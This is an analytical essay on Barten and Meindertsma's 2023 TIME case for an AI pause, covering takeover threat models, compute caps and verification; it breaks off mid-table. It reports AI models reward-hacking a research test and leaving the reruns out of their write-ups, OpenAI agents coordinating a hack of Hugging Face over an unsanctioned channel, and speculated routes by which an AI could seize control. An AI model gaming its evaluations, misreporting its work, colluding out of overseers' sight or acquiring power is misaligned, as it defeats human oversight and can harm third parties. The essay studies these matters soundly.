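# Barten and Meindertsma's 2023 TIME case for an international AI pause

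## The article, its authors and the calls for a pause in 2023

*An AI Pause Is Humanity's Best Bet For Preventing Extinction* is an opinion article by Otto Barten and Joep Meindertsma that TIME published on 20 July 2023. They want governments to prohibit the training of any AI model likely to exceed the capabilities of GPT-4, the language model that the American company OpenAI had released in March of that year. They argue that an AI that matched people at most intellectual work could also do AI research, so it might improve itself repeatedly until it far outstripped its makers. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that such a system would act as people want, they argue, and it could wipe out humanity as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. People normally make a technology safe by trial and error, but with such a system the first error could cause human extinction. Competing companies have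 little reason to stop, so Barten and Meindertsma want governments to stop them, first in the United States and the United Kingdom and then everywhere by treaty. The ban would lift only when regulators accepted that a more capable model would not escape control. Barten and Meindertsma grant that this may look unrealistic in 2023, but they predict that support will grow as AI advances.

Barten directs the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit he founded in Amsterdam in May 2021. He trained as a physicist and sustainable-energy engineer, and had earlier founded and sold a company that worked on smart charging for electric cars. In its introductory post, the Existential Risk Observatory said it was founded because researchers who study threats to human survival seldom address the general public, and most people have never heard of the subject. The founders favoured traditional media over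 social media, and measured success by counting articles in major news outlets that used the words "existential risk" in a relevant sense. Their first target was to raise the Dutch count by at least 25% by the end of March 2022. The TIME article used the same approach to reach a much larger audience.

Meindertsma, a software entrepreneur, came to the subject later. In *Safety First*, a profile for the magazine WIRED, Meaker (2023) traced his alarm to the sudden growth of AI after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Meindertsma said then that he cried every other day. He put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. The group began with a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Meindertsma recalled in Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it* (2024)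 that seven people took part. When the TIME article came out, the movement behind it was about two months old and very small.

The two organisations have ties to each other and to the best-known pause proposal of that spring, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reported for Fortune that the letter inspired PauseAI's name and that the institute is now the group's largest single funder. Barten now sits on PauseAI's global board, which Meindertsma chairs. The funding and the board seat may both postdate the article, so they are weak evidence about 2023, but they suggest some caution in counting these groups as independent voices.

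### The terms of the argument

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will go extinct, or that it will survive but permanently lose its long-term prospects, for example under a global tyranny that never ends. Barten and Meindertsma write almost entirely about extinction.

Barten and Meindertsma use "human-level AI" to mean AI that can do a broad range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people can. Others call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In an earlier article, Barten had used a stricter definition, under which an AGI can do *any* cognitive task at human level. AI would meet the looser definition sooner, perhaps long before it could do everything a person can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and the article describes it as "godlike". The supposed route from human-level AI to superintelligence is an intelligence explosion,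 a feedback loop in which AI improves AI.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and values that people intend it to have, so that it does not aim to do harm. Containment prevents a system from doing harm whatever its goals, because people keep it boxed in or can switch it off. Barten and Meindertsma believe that the leading companies have given up on containing a superintelligence and are relying on alignment, which they call an open scientific problem.

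The proposed ban relies on a measure called training compute. Developers train a model by running an enormous number of calculations that gradually adjust its internal settings, and training compute is the total number of those calculations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Nobody can test a model before it is trained, but a developer can work out the compute for a training run beforehand. Models trained with more compute have also tended to be more capable. A regulator could therefore use compute as a stand-in for capability and forbid training runs above a set amount, called a compute threshold. Because better methods can produce more capable models with the same amount of compute, Barten and Meindertsma want regulators to correct the measure over time.

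### From warnings to demands

Barten had made much of the case before he asked for a pause. TIME's *Otto Barten* page lists an earlier article, dated 27 February 2023, that he wrote with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In *Why Uncontrollable AI Looks More Likely Than Ever*, Barten and Yampolskiy (2023) described the same feedback loop of self-improving AI and also asked whose values an aligned system would serve. Their remedies were mild and did not include a ban on training. They wanted companies to employ more safety researchers than the roughly 100 people then in the field, experts to study urgently how to make the technology safe or regulate it internationally, and everyone else to read up on the subject.

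Within five months Barten was calling for a pause, and by then several other people had brought the idea into public debate. The first major call was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures, including those of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, and Elon Musk. The signatories wanted AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check them. The letter's grounds included propaganda and job losses as well as the fear that machines might one day outnumber and replace people, so a reader could sign it without believing that extinction was at all likely. Barten and Meindertsma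 made a narrower case, which rested on extinction.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who had worked on the problem for some twenty years, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. His reply appeared in TIME on 29 March. He expected that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current conditions, everyone on Earth would die. He wrote that a six-month halt was better than none, but that making such an AI safe could easily take thirty years or more. He proposed shutting down all the large computer clusters companies use to train AI and tracking every sale of the specialised chips inside them. He wanted countries to make agreements at once to keep the forbidden work from moving abroad, and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Two days later he added that the nuclear risk he meant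 was retaliation by another country, and that he was not calling for a nuclear first strike. He also wrote that he did not expect anyone to adopt the plan.

PauseAI, founded in May, took the demand for a pause to street protests. In the press release for its Brussels protest, PauseAI (2023) argued that companies would not give up their competitive positions voluntarily, so governments had to impose the pause. Because no country wants to be the first to stop either, the group called for an international summit. Meindertsma told Euronews (2023) in June that he wanted one government to take the lead, organise that summit and implement a moratorium.

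On 30 May, a week after the protest, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, put the number of signatories at more than 350. They included Bengio and his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, as well as the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies that a ban would affect first.

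Barten and Meindertsma quote the statement near the top of their article as a sign that the danger is now widely recognised. It is good evidence of that, but it doesn't support a pause, because the signatories didn't ask for one and the company heads among them went on training larger models. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI on "A Statement on AI Risk" and Next Steps* (2023) endorsed the statement and added the institute's own recommendations, which were treaties modelled on those against nuclear and biological weapons, an international agency, licences for the most powerful systems and, once again, a pause. The institute noted that there had been no hint of even a slowdown in the two months since its letter.

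### Three proposals for a halt

The letter, Yudkowsky's essay and the July article are all called pause proposals, but they would require quite different things.

| | Open letter, March 2023 | Yudkowsky's essay, March 2023 | Barten and Meindertsma, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must stop | All AI labs, by their own choice; governments step in if the labs do not act quickly | Everyone worldwide, including governments and militaries | All developers, by order of the state: first in the US and UK, later under a treaty |
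| What must stop | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All large training runs and the large computer clusters behind them, with a ceiling on compute that falls over the years | Training of models likely to exceed GPT-4, with training compute as the measure |
| For how long | At least six months | Indefinitely | No end date |
| What ends the halt | No condition beyond the minimum term | No stated condition | Regulators accept that a model poses no risk of an uncontrolled intelligence explosion or a takeover |

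In the table's second row, the article is close to the letter. Both set the limit at GPT-4, so companies could keep selling and using the models they already had. Yudkowsky instead proposed a ceiling that would keep falling and could in time rule out training runs that were ordinary in 2023. He would have considered one exception, for AI trained solely on problems in biology, but was ready to drop it if it complicated matters.

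The letter set a standard of safety but did not make the end of the pause depend on meeting it. Its signatories wanted rules that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and they held that nobody should develop powerful AI without well-founded confidence in the result. On a literal reading, though, a lab that stopped for six months and then resumed would have met the letter's central request. Yudkowsky's position implies that solving alignment would end the halt, since he called for it only because alignment is unsolved, but he proposed no test for a solution and no body to judge one. Barten and Meindertsma left the decision to regulators and put the burden of proof on whoever wants to train the next model. In the 2024 interview, Meindertsma drew much the same distinction between PauseAI and the letter, saying that the pause should last as long as it takes to make AI safe.

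Yudkowsky wrote openly about force because he thought that honest advocates of a law should admit the harm that enforcing it may cause. Barten and Meindertsma mention an international agency and hardware monitoring. They do not discuss what should happen to a country that refuses to take part, which makes their proposal easier to read but not obviously easier to carry out.

### What was new in July

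Most of the article's ideas had appeared earlier. The GPT-4 threshold came from the letter, as did the idea of a government moratorium, which the signatories had proposed as a fallback and Barten and Meindertsma made the first step. PauseAI had already argued in May that companies would not stop by themselves. Yudkowsky had proposed adjusting a compute limit to account for better training methods and had stressed that humanity would get no second try. The Future of Life Institute had asked for treaties and an agency. The article also reuses a remark by the investor Jaan Tallinn, quoted in PauseAI's press release, about how dangerous people inside the labs believe their own work to be.

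Barten and Meindertsma added to the case for a pause by changing the order of the steps. In May, PauseAI had treated a national pause as difficult and looked to a summit to get round the problem. Barten and Meindertsma put national bans first. The leading labs were in the United States and the United Kingdom, so in their view bans in those two countries could halt the front-runners "on very short notice", before other countries had agreed to anything. A treaty would follow in the medium term, because rival nations would not hold back for long while others caught up. The British government was already planning an AI safety summit for that autumn, which Barten and Meindertsma saw as a fitting moment to sign. They advised against leaving China out. Control of computer hardware would come later still, to keep the pause enforceable.

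The other addition was a set of conditions for resuming training, with two levels of strictness. A developer could train a particular model beyond GPT-4 once regulators accepted that neither its training nor its use would risk an uncontrolled intelligence explosion or a takeover. Training models that do carry those risks would require a decisive solution to alignment and progress on questions such as how to combine different people's conflicting values. That last question is not technical, and philosophers and politicians have worked on it for centuries without settling it. A ban that waits for the answer could last a very long time, even if engineers solved the technical part quickly.

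## Why the authors think continued development risks extinction

Barten and Meindertsma set strict conditions for resuming training because they think that a single mistake could be final. They make the case in running prose, but it comes apart into seven premises:

1. AI may already be close to human level.
2. Human-level AI could do AI research, and could therefore improve AI over and over until the result was a superintelligence.
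3. A superintelligence would achieve whatever goal it had, and people could not stop it.
4. Human extinction could be a side effect of that goal, even if nobody wanted it.
5. Nobody knows how to give such a system the right goal.
6. Competition pushes companies to go ahead anyway, and to hurry.
7. The first failure could be the last, so people could not learn by trial and error.

The argument depends mostly on two of these claims: that nobody could stop a superintelligence, and that nobody knows how to give it the right goal. A bad goal would do limited damage if people could reliably switch the system off, and they would have much less need to switch it off if they could reliably choose its goal. How soon human-level AI arrives mainly affects the urgency. If it were fifty years away, the danger would be the same, but a ban in 2023 would be hard to justify.

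In Barten and Meindertsma's argument, the intelligence explosion is the route to superintelligence, though a slower route could also lead there. It is also the main reason to doubt that people could learn from failures as AI improved. Developers would probably see many small failures they could study if AI improved gradually, but they might not have time to study them if it went from roughly human to far beyond human in a few weeks. Competition doesn't make the technology itself more dangerous, but it explains why Barten and Meindertsma appeal to governments instead of asking companies to be careful.

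### Toby Ord's estimates

Before they explain how AI could kill everyone, Barten and Meindertsma appeal to people who study such risks for a living. Their main authority is *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. By their account, Ord thinks AI is likelier to cause human extinction than climate change, pandemics, asteroid strikes, supervolcanoes and nuclear war combined. Ord's estimates cover the next hundred years:

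| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks from human activity, such as nanotechnology or a lasting dystopia | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All causes together | 1 in 6 |

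Wiblin, Koehler and Harris's *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (2020) gives the figures for pandemics, and AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) gives those for nuclear war and climate change. Most of the others come from MichaelA's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020). Ord estimates that the existential risk from all natural causes combined, including asteroids and supervolcanoes, is no higher than the risk from nuclear war alone.

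The article therefore ranks the risks correctly, since the other risks it lists add up to less than 4%, against 10% for AI. But Ord was estimating existential catastrophe, which includes unrecoverable collapse or dystopia as well as extinction. An AI that took control and kept people alive but permanently powerless would count. His estimate for *extinction* from AI can't be higher than 10% and may be much lower. MichaelA also found it unclear which AI disasters the figure covers. Ord wrote mostly about an AI that seizes control, but he also mentioned deliberate misuse and a gradual shift to a world run by machines.

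Ord warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. If his AI estimate were three times too high and his estimate for engineered pandemics were correct, the two risks would be equal. MichaelA suspected that the estimates could be off by more than a factor of three, and *Critical review of The Precipice* argues that neither AI nor engineered pandemics pose nearly as high a risk as Ord thinks.

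A more basic problem with citing Ord is that he was judging much the same scenario that the article describes, so his estimate is not independent evidence for it. It shows that a careful person who spent years on the subject found the scenario fairly plausible. The article also cites the investor Jaan Tallinn, who said he had met nobody in an AI lab who put the risk of "blowing up the planet" with a next-generation model below 1%. This is weaker evidence still, because it only describes the people he happened to meet. Companies have trained several generations of models since then without such a catastrophe, but that would be the expected result even if each had carried a 1% risk.

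### Whether AI is starting to improve itself

The article's only other support for an intelligence explosion is its claim that the feedback loop has no scientifically established limits. The claim is true but proves little, because a feedback loop can exist and still run slowly.

The argument depends on how quickly AI research gets harder. Suppose that each doubling of AI's capability also doubles the speed of AI research, but takes *k* times as much research as the doubling before. Each doubling then takes *k*/2 times as long as the last. If *k* is below 2, the doublings come faster and faster, leading to an explosion in capability. If *k* is above 2, progress slows even though AI is doing more and more of the work. Real research also needs chips and time for experiments, which this calculation leaves out. Barten and Meindertsma in effect assume a low *k* and give no reason for it.

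Nobody could observe such a loop in 2023. Three years later there is some evidence that one has begun, most directly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team from METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration.

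The estimate is loose, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and Lorica notes that it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear right answers, which are rare in ordinary research. Outsiders can't check the work properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. Still, Anthropic's own figures also suggest a speedup. The company said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two, and Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.

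Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, reached a similar result using a different method. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated from this figure that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. He had to assume that each line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

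METR measured the speed of research but did not measure *k* from the calculation above. Working twice as fast does not by itself put a company in an intelligence explosion. The team also looked for obstacles that would stop further acceleration over the next year and found no obvious ones.

A test by the research group Epoch AI gives a more sober picture of what AI can do without people. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group asked two models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 hours of processor time, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human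 technique's gain, adjusted for how much its method slowed training, and seems to have done so by copying older methods. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training did better but still fell short. Owen and Bye conclude that coming up with ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks.

This was one task, and the standard was a published success that most human researchers would also struggle to match quickly. Still, the result is compatible with METR's. AI can greatly speed up research while people choose the questions and check the answers, even if it can't run the research itself. A full intelligence explosion would probably need AI that can run the research. Anthropic took a similar view in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, the company said that no AI could yet design its own successor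 without human help, but that this "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

Evidence since 2023 has supported the premise that human-level AI may be near. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined. Epoch AI's staff also gave AI models some of their own regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The best models scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). That is short of a competent employee, but in an earlier and smaller trial, AI had failed every task that Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho took from his own job.

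### Whether people would lose

Barten and Meindertsma describe several ways a superintelligence could achieve its goals. It could hack much of the internet and use the hardware connected to it. It could flood social media with stories persuasive enough to replace people's picture of reality. It could also earn or steal money and pay people to do what it needed. They admit that nobody can predict which method it would use, but compare this to playing against the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, where an ordinary player can't predict Carlsen's moves but can predict that he will win.

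This comparison drew the main criticism of the article when it appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible. One commenter called the article a reasonable summary of the case for a pause, but thought it relied too heavily on "god-like AI" and that the chess analogy was bad. The commenter argued that the cleverer side can lose if it starts from a worse position, giving two examples: they could beat a top chess program that played without its queen, and they would lose a cage fight with a bear despite having a PhD. They added that people know from Carlsen's past games that he wins, whereas there is no record of wars between humans and AI. The commenter thought an AI victory was unlikely but not absurd, and wanted those who expect one to prove it.

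Another commenter replied that AI would not start from a worse position. The commenter argued that having taken in nearly all the world's written information is a large advantage in itself, and that AI would act so fast that people would seem like plants or rocks to it. They also asked what could count as proof, short of an actual catastrophe.

The critic is right about the chess analogy, because chess starts with equal pieces and the two sides disagree about whether people and AI would start with equal resources. The reply's points about knowledge and speed are weaker than they look. Knowing how a power station works doesn't put anyone in charge of it, and although speed helps a great deal with hacking, a factory takes time to build however fast its designer thinks. A better reply would be that the starting position can change. Companies give AI agents access to servers, code and money because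 this makes the agents more useful, so an AI might acquire most of its resources before any conflict began. The reply should have offered more evidence, though the critic asks for too much. Experiments and small incidents can show, without a war, how AI systems behave when their goals conflict with people's.

Barten and Meindertsma argue that an unbeatable AI might drive humans extinct without having any reason to harm them. They compare it to people, who have unintentionally driven many species extinct while farming or growing their economies. The comparison is a fair illustration of how a powerful species harms weaker ones by neglect, though people have left plenty of other species alive. For the side effects to kill everyone, the AI must push its goal "to its extremity", and Barten and Meindertsma never explain why it would. An AI that wanted a limited amount of something might leave people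 plenty of room.

### Two objections to alignment

The companies' answer to all this is alignment, and the article has two objections to it.

One problem is that people don't agree on what an aligned AI should want. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a textile worker in Bangladesh may want completely different things from a superintelligence. Democracy is the best known way to settle such differences, but Barten and Meindertsma doubt that today's political systems could control a superintelligence, which might carry out the wishes of a few chief executives worldwide. They add that people are bad at foreseeing what new technology will do. The inventors of steam and combustion engines did not plan the climate crisis, and an AI that faithfully applied today's values could cause something worse.

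This objection is serious, but it adds little support to the claim that AI risks extinction. Altman and the textile worker presumably both want humanity to survive, so an AI aligned with either would try to avoid killing everyone. Disagreement over values matters more for who would hold power and for the risk of a permanent tyranny. It supports the extinction claim only through the unforeseen side effects, or if someone gave the AI a murderous goal.

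The second, more important objection is technical. A model can learn the wrong goal in training, with the error becoming apparent only later. The article calls this inner misalignment. Suppose developers train a program on mazes in which the exit is always on the right. The program may learn to go right rather than to look for the exit, and it will score perfectly until it is given a maze with the exit elsewhere. The article says this has already happened in existing AI but gives no example.

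Epoch AI's test clearly showed a related fault called reward hacking, in which an AI raises its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. When the two models struggled to find a better technique, they reran almost identical training runs so that chance would make a useless method look good. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model that happened to score well). Its write-up barely mentioned the reruns, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. Unlike the maze program, which never learned what its developers wanted, these models apparently understood that the reruns would inflate their results and went ahead anyway, though Owen and Bye leave open how far this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that OpenAI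 had already acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheats, in the safety document it published with the model.

The premise that alignment is unsolved still holds in 2026, for models far more capable than GPT-4. It is less certain how strongly that premise supports the claim of extinction risk. The researchers caught the inflated scores by reading the models' transcripts, and inflating a score on a coding task does not show that a model would take over the world to get a good result.

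### Haste, and having only one try

Barten and Meindertsma argue that cautious AI companies lose out in the market. They write that OpenAI tested and fine-tuned GPT-4 for seven months and published a detailed safety report with it, whereas "a panicked Google" released its rival model PaLM 2 a few months later with no mention of similar tests. This is weak evidence, because a company can run tests without mentioning them where a journalist would look, and one pair of releases can't establish how an industry behaves. The example even counts slightly against the claim, since OpenAI started the rush yet spent seven months testing and fine-tuning its model.

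Later events give the premise better support. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down, and Brinsa reports that his first concern was AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI. METR assessed the same period and found Anthropic moving at twice its former speed. A government rule could help here, because a company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down may still refuse to do so alone.

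The case for not building superintelligence, rather than just calling it dangerous, depends most on the claim that people get only one try. That is plausible for the superintelligence itself, but many systems come before it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators could study what the agents had done and publish the results, so trial and error worked much as it should. But one of them, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. The disagreement is about whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to much stronger ones. Many probably will if AI improves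 steadily, but in an intelligence explosion the gap between the last system people understood and the first they couldn't stop might be too wide for those lessons to apply.

### A choice between two options

From these premises, Barten and Meindertsma conclude that humanity faces a "stark choice" between pausing AI at a safe level and continuing to develop it indefinitely. Even in 2023 there were other options. The Future of Life Institute had asked for licences for the most powerful systems. Governments could have required safety tests before each release, or targeted the intelligence explosion directly by forbidding companies to let AI do AI research without close human supervision. Barten himself later proposed a treaty under which states would halt training only if the risk became unacceptable. The article's own plan also falls between its two options, since regulators could approve individual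 models beyond GPT-4. In practice it is closer to a very strict licensing system than to a permanent stop.

The choice is stark only if nobody can tell in advance which model will be dangerous. In that case, every option that lets companies train models up to some limit risks setting that limit too high. There is some evidence for this worry. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the capabilities most relevant to an intelligence explosion are also getting harder to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

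The history since 2023 suggests that GPT-4 was too early a place to draw the line. Companies have since trained far more capable models, and by Anthropic's account AI still could not fully improve itself in June 2026. A ban in July 2023 would have come at least three years before the danger it was meant to prevent. Barten and Meindertsma could answer that nobody knew this at the time, and that stopping too early is a much smaller mistake than stopping too late. That answer is reasonable if a pause does little harm, but they do not estimate what people would lose by going without better AI for years.

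## How the pause was meant to work, and whether it could

Barten and Meindertsma describe their pause in four short paragraphs and give no numbers. PauseAI (2024) later supplied some. The October 2024 version of its proposal would ban training any general AI model that has more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or is expected to be more capable than GPT-4. Narrow systems, such as a program that reads medical scans, would be exempt. Critics have raised many objections to designs like this, but almost all address pause proposals in general rather than the article.

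### A cap on training compute

The 10²⁵ FLOP limit is well below the compute used in the largest training runs, which have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But the limit is lenient compared with other treaty proposals. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that others would start regulating models at 10²¹, 10²³ or 10²⁴ FLOP.

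A fixed limit would not have kept AI at GPT-4's level. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, has drafted its own treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Both models came out in 2025, outperform GPT-4 and have fewer than 10¹² parameters. Only PauseAI's third condition, expected capability, would have stopped them. PauseAI concedes in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* that this condition is tricky to enforce, because it is hard to predict a model's capabilities before training it.

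This is why Barten and Meindertsma wanted regulators to adjust the cap for algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a given amount of compute produces.

### How fast the cap must fall

Suppose efficiency triples every year, so that matching GPT-4 takes a third as much compute as it did the year before. To hold capability constant, regulators would have to divide the cap by 3 every year. After *t* years the cap would be 10²⁵ / 3ᵗ FLOP, or about 3.7 × 10²³ after three years and 4.1 × 10²² after five. The five-year cap would rule out a training run as large as the one for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

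Tripling is close to a 2024 estimate described in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). That study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain each year. Several newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central figure of sixfold, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a still higher figure.

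| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the rate comes from | Cap after three years (FLOP) | Cap after five years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| 3× | Illustration | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.1 × 10²² |
| 6× | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4.6 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²¹ |
| 10× | Epoch AI | 1.0 × 10²² | 1.0 × 10²⁰ |
| 60× | MIRI | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ |

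All these rates are uncertain. Epoch AI's 80% range runs from 2 to 50, and MIRI's figure depends partly on weights that its author chose by judgement. But even at the slowest rate, regulators would have to cut the cap to an eighth of its original level within three years.

Barten and Meindertsma thought enforcement was realistic because only large AI companies or data centres could train leading models. That was true in 2023, but it becomes less true each year as the cap falls. Scher and colleagues price a cluster of 16 H100s, the Nvidia chips many AI companies used in 2023, at about $500,000. At half its top speed, the cluster performs roughly 8 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 40 years. If training efficiency tripled every year, then after five years the same cluster could match GPT-4 in two months. At Epoch AI's rate, three years of progress would be enough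 to do this in two weeks. Regulators would then have to monitor anyone who could spend $500,000 on chips.

Some evidence suggests that the cap would not have to fall so steeply. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that efficiency gains are much smaller in small training runs, perhaps 20-fold over a decade at 10¹⁶ FLOP, compared with 22,000-fold in an earlier estimate that ignored scale. Epoch AI also credits much of the recent gain to better training data, some of which other models produce, and a pause would leave developers without stronger models to learn from. However, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that the compute needed for modest capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period it covers. This finding may be more relevant, because GPT-4's level is modest by now.

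Regulators would also have to track how fast efficiency was improving. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which Meindertsma co-wrote, proposes that an expert panel lower the cap whenever a model reaches a given score with less compute than before. The paper admits that the tests are not yet good enough and that the cap would need a wide safety margin. The margin matters because the panel would learn of each improvement only after someone had used it. If efficiency rises tenfold a year and the panel meets once a year, the cap will be ten times too high by the next meeting.

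### Holding back better methods

Regulators could leave the cap unchanged if training methods stopped improving. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that makes general AI more capable, as well as large training runs. They dislike restricting research but think it necessary, because otherwise ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. Peter Barnett, also of MIRI, thinks in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a halt would probably need some limits on research to last more than a few months. Without them, the word "pause" is misleading. Finke points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) that AI would keep improving under a compute limit through better data and algorithms.

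The article doesn't mention research bans. PauseAI's proposal suggests a narrower measure, limiting the publication of more efficient training methods by means similar to those governments use against illegal pornography. That would slow the spread of new methods but not stop a company from developing them in private.

A research ban is much harder to check than a compute cap. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check one, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, but says that some are not ready for use. Few people can do the research, which would help inspectors. Scher and colleagues put the number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough to interview. Interviews would be of little use, however, once AI systems could do the research.

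### Two national bans, then a treaty

The best-known objection to a pause is that rivals, especially China, would keep developing AI. Barten and Meindertsma's national bans would have worked only until other countries caught up. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If the United States and China both halted but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, others might take a couple of years to catch up. Finke puts the American lead at around seven months.

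PauseAI accepts that a national pause might fail for this reason. It proposes a treaty enforced by economic sanctions against countries that break it and, in extreme cases, by military force. The article leaves China's participation to the medium term, whereas MIRI's draft gives the United States and China joint control from the start. Given a lead of seven months, MIRI's order makes more sense. A national ban could still show that a government was serious, but the treaty would have to follow within months, and arms-control talks often take years.

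Someone might also build the forbidden AI in secret. PauseAI replies that governments can track chip sales, and that non-state groups are unlikely to gather the resources in secret until at least a decade after the big companies could. The efficiency figures make that doubtful. If efficiency tripled every year, a $1 billion training run would cost about $4 million after five years and $17,000 after ten, even if chips got no cheaper. PauseAI's estimate of a decade is reliable only if governments also hold back research.

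### What inspectors could check

The hardware monitoring that Barten and Meindertsma wanted is feasible now for the biggest sites. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) noted that one H100 uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them draws as much power as a town. He also estimated that about three factories in the world make the central component of nearly all AI chips, so inspectors could track new chips from the factory. He was much less sure that they could find small clusters.

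Finding the chips does not reveal what their owners do with them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 methods of monitoring and control and concluded that those a treaty needs most are the least developed. The ratings for six of them show the pattern:

| Method | What it could show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | Which chips are on site | Ready | Inspectors can't be everywhere all the time |
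| Measuring power use and heat | Where large clusters are | Ready for rough detection | Climate simulations and other heavy computing look similar |
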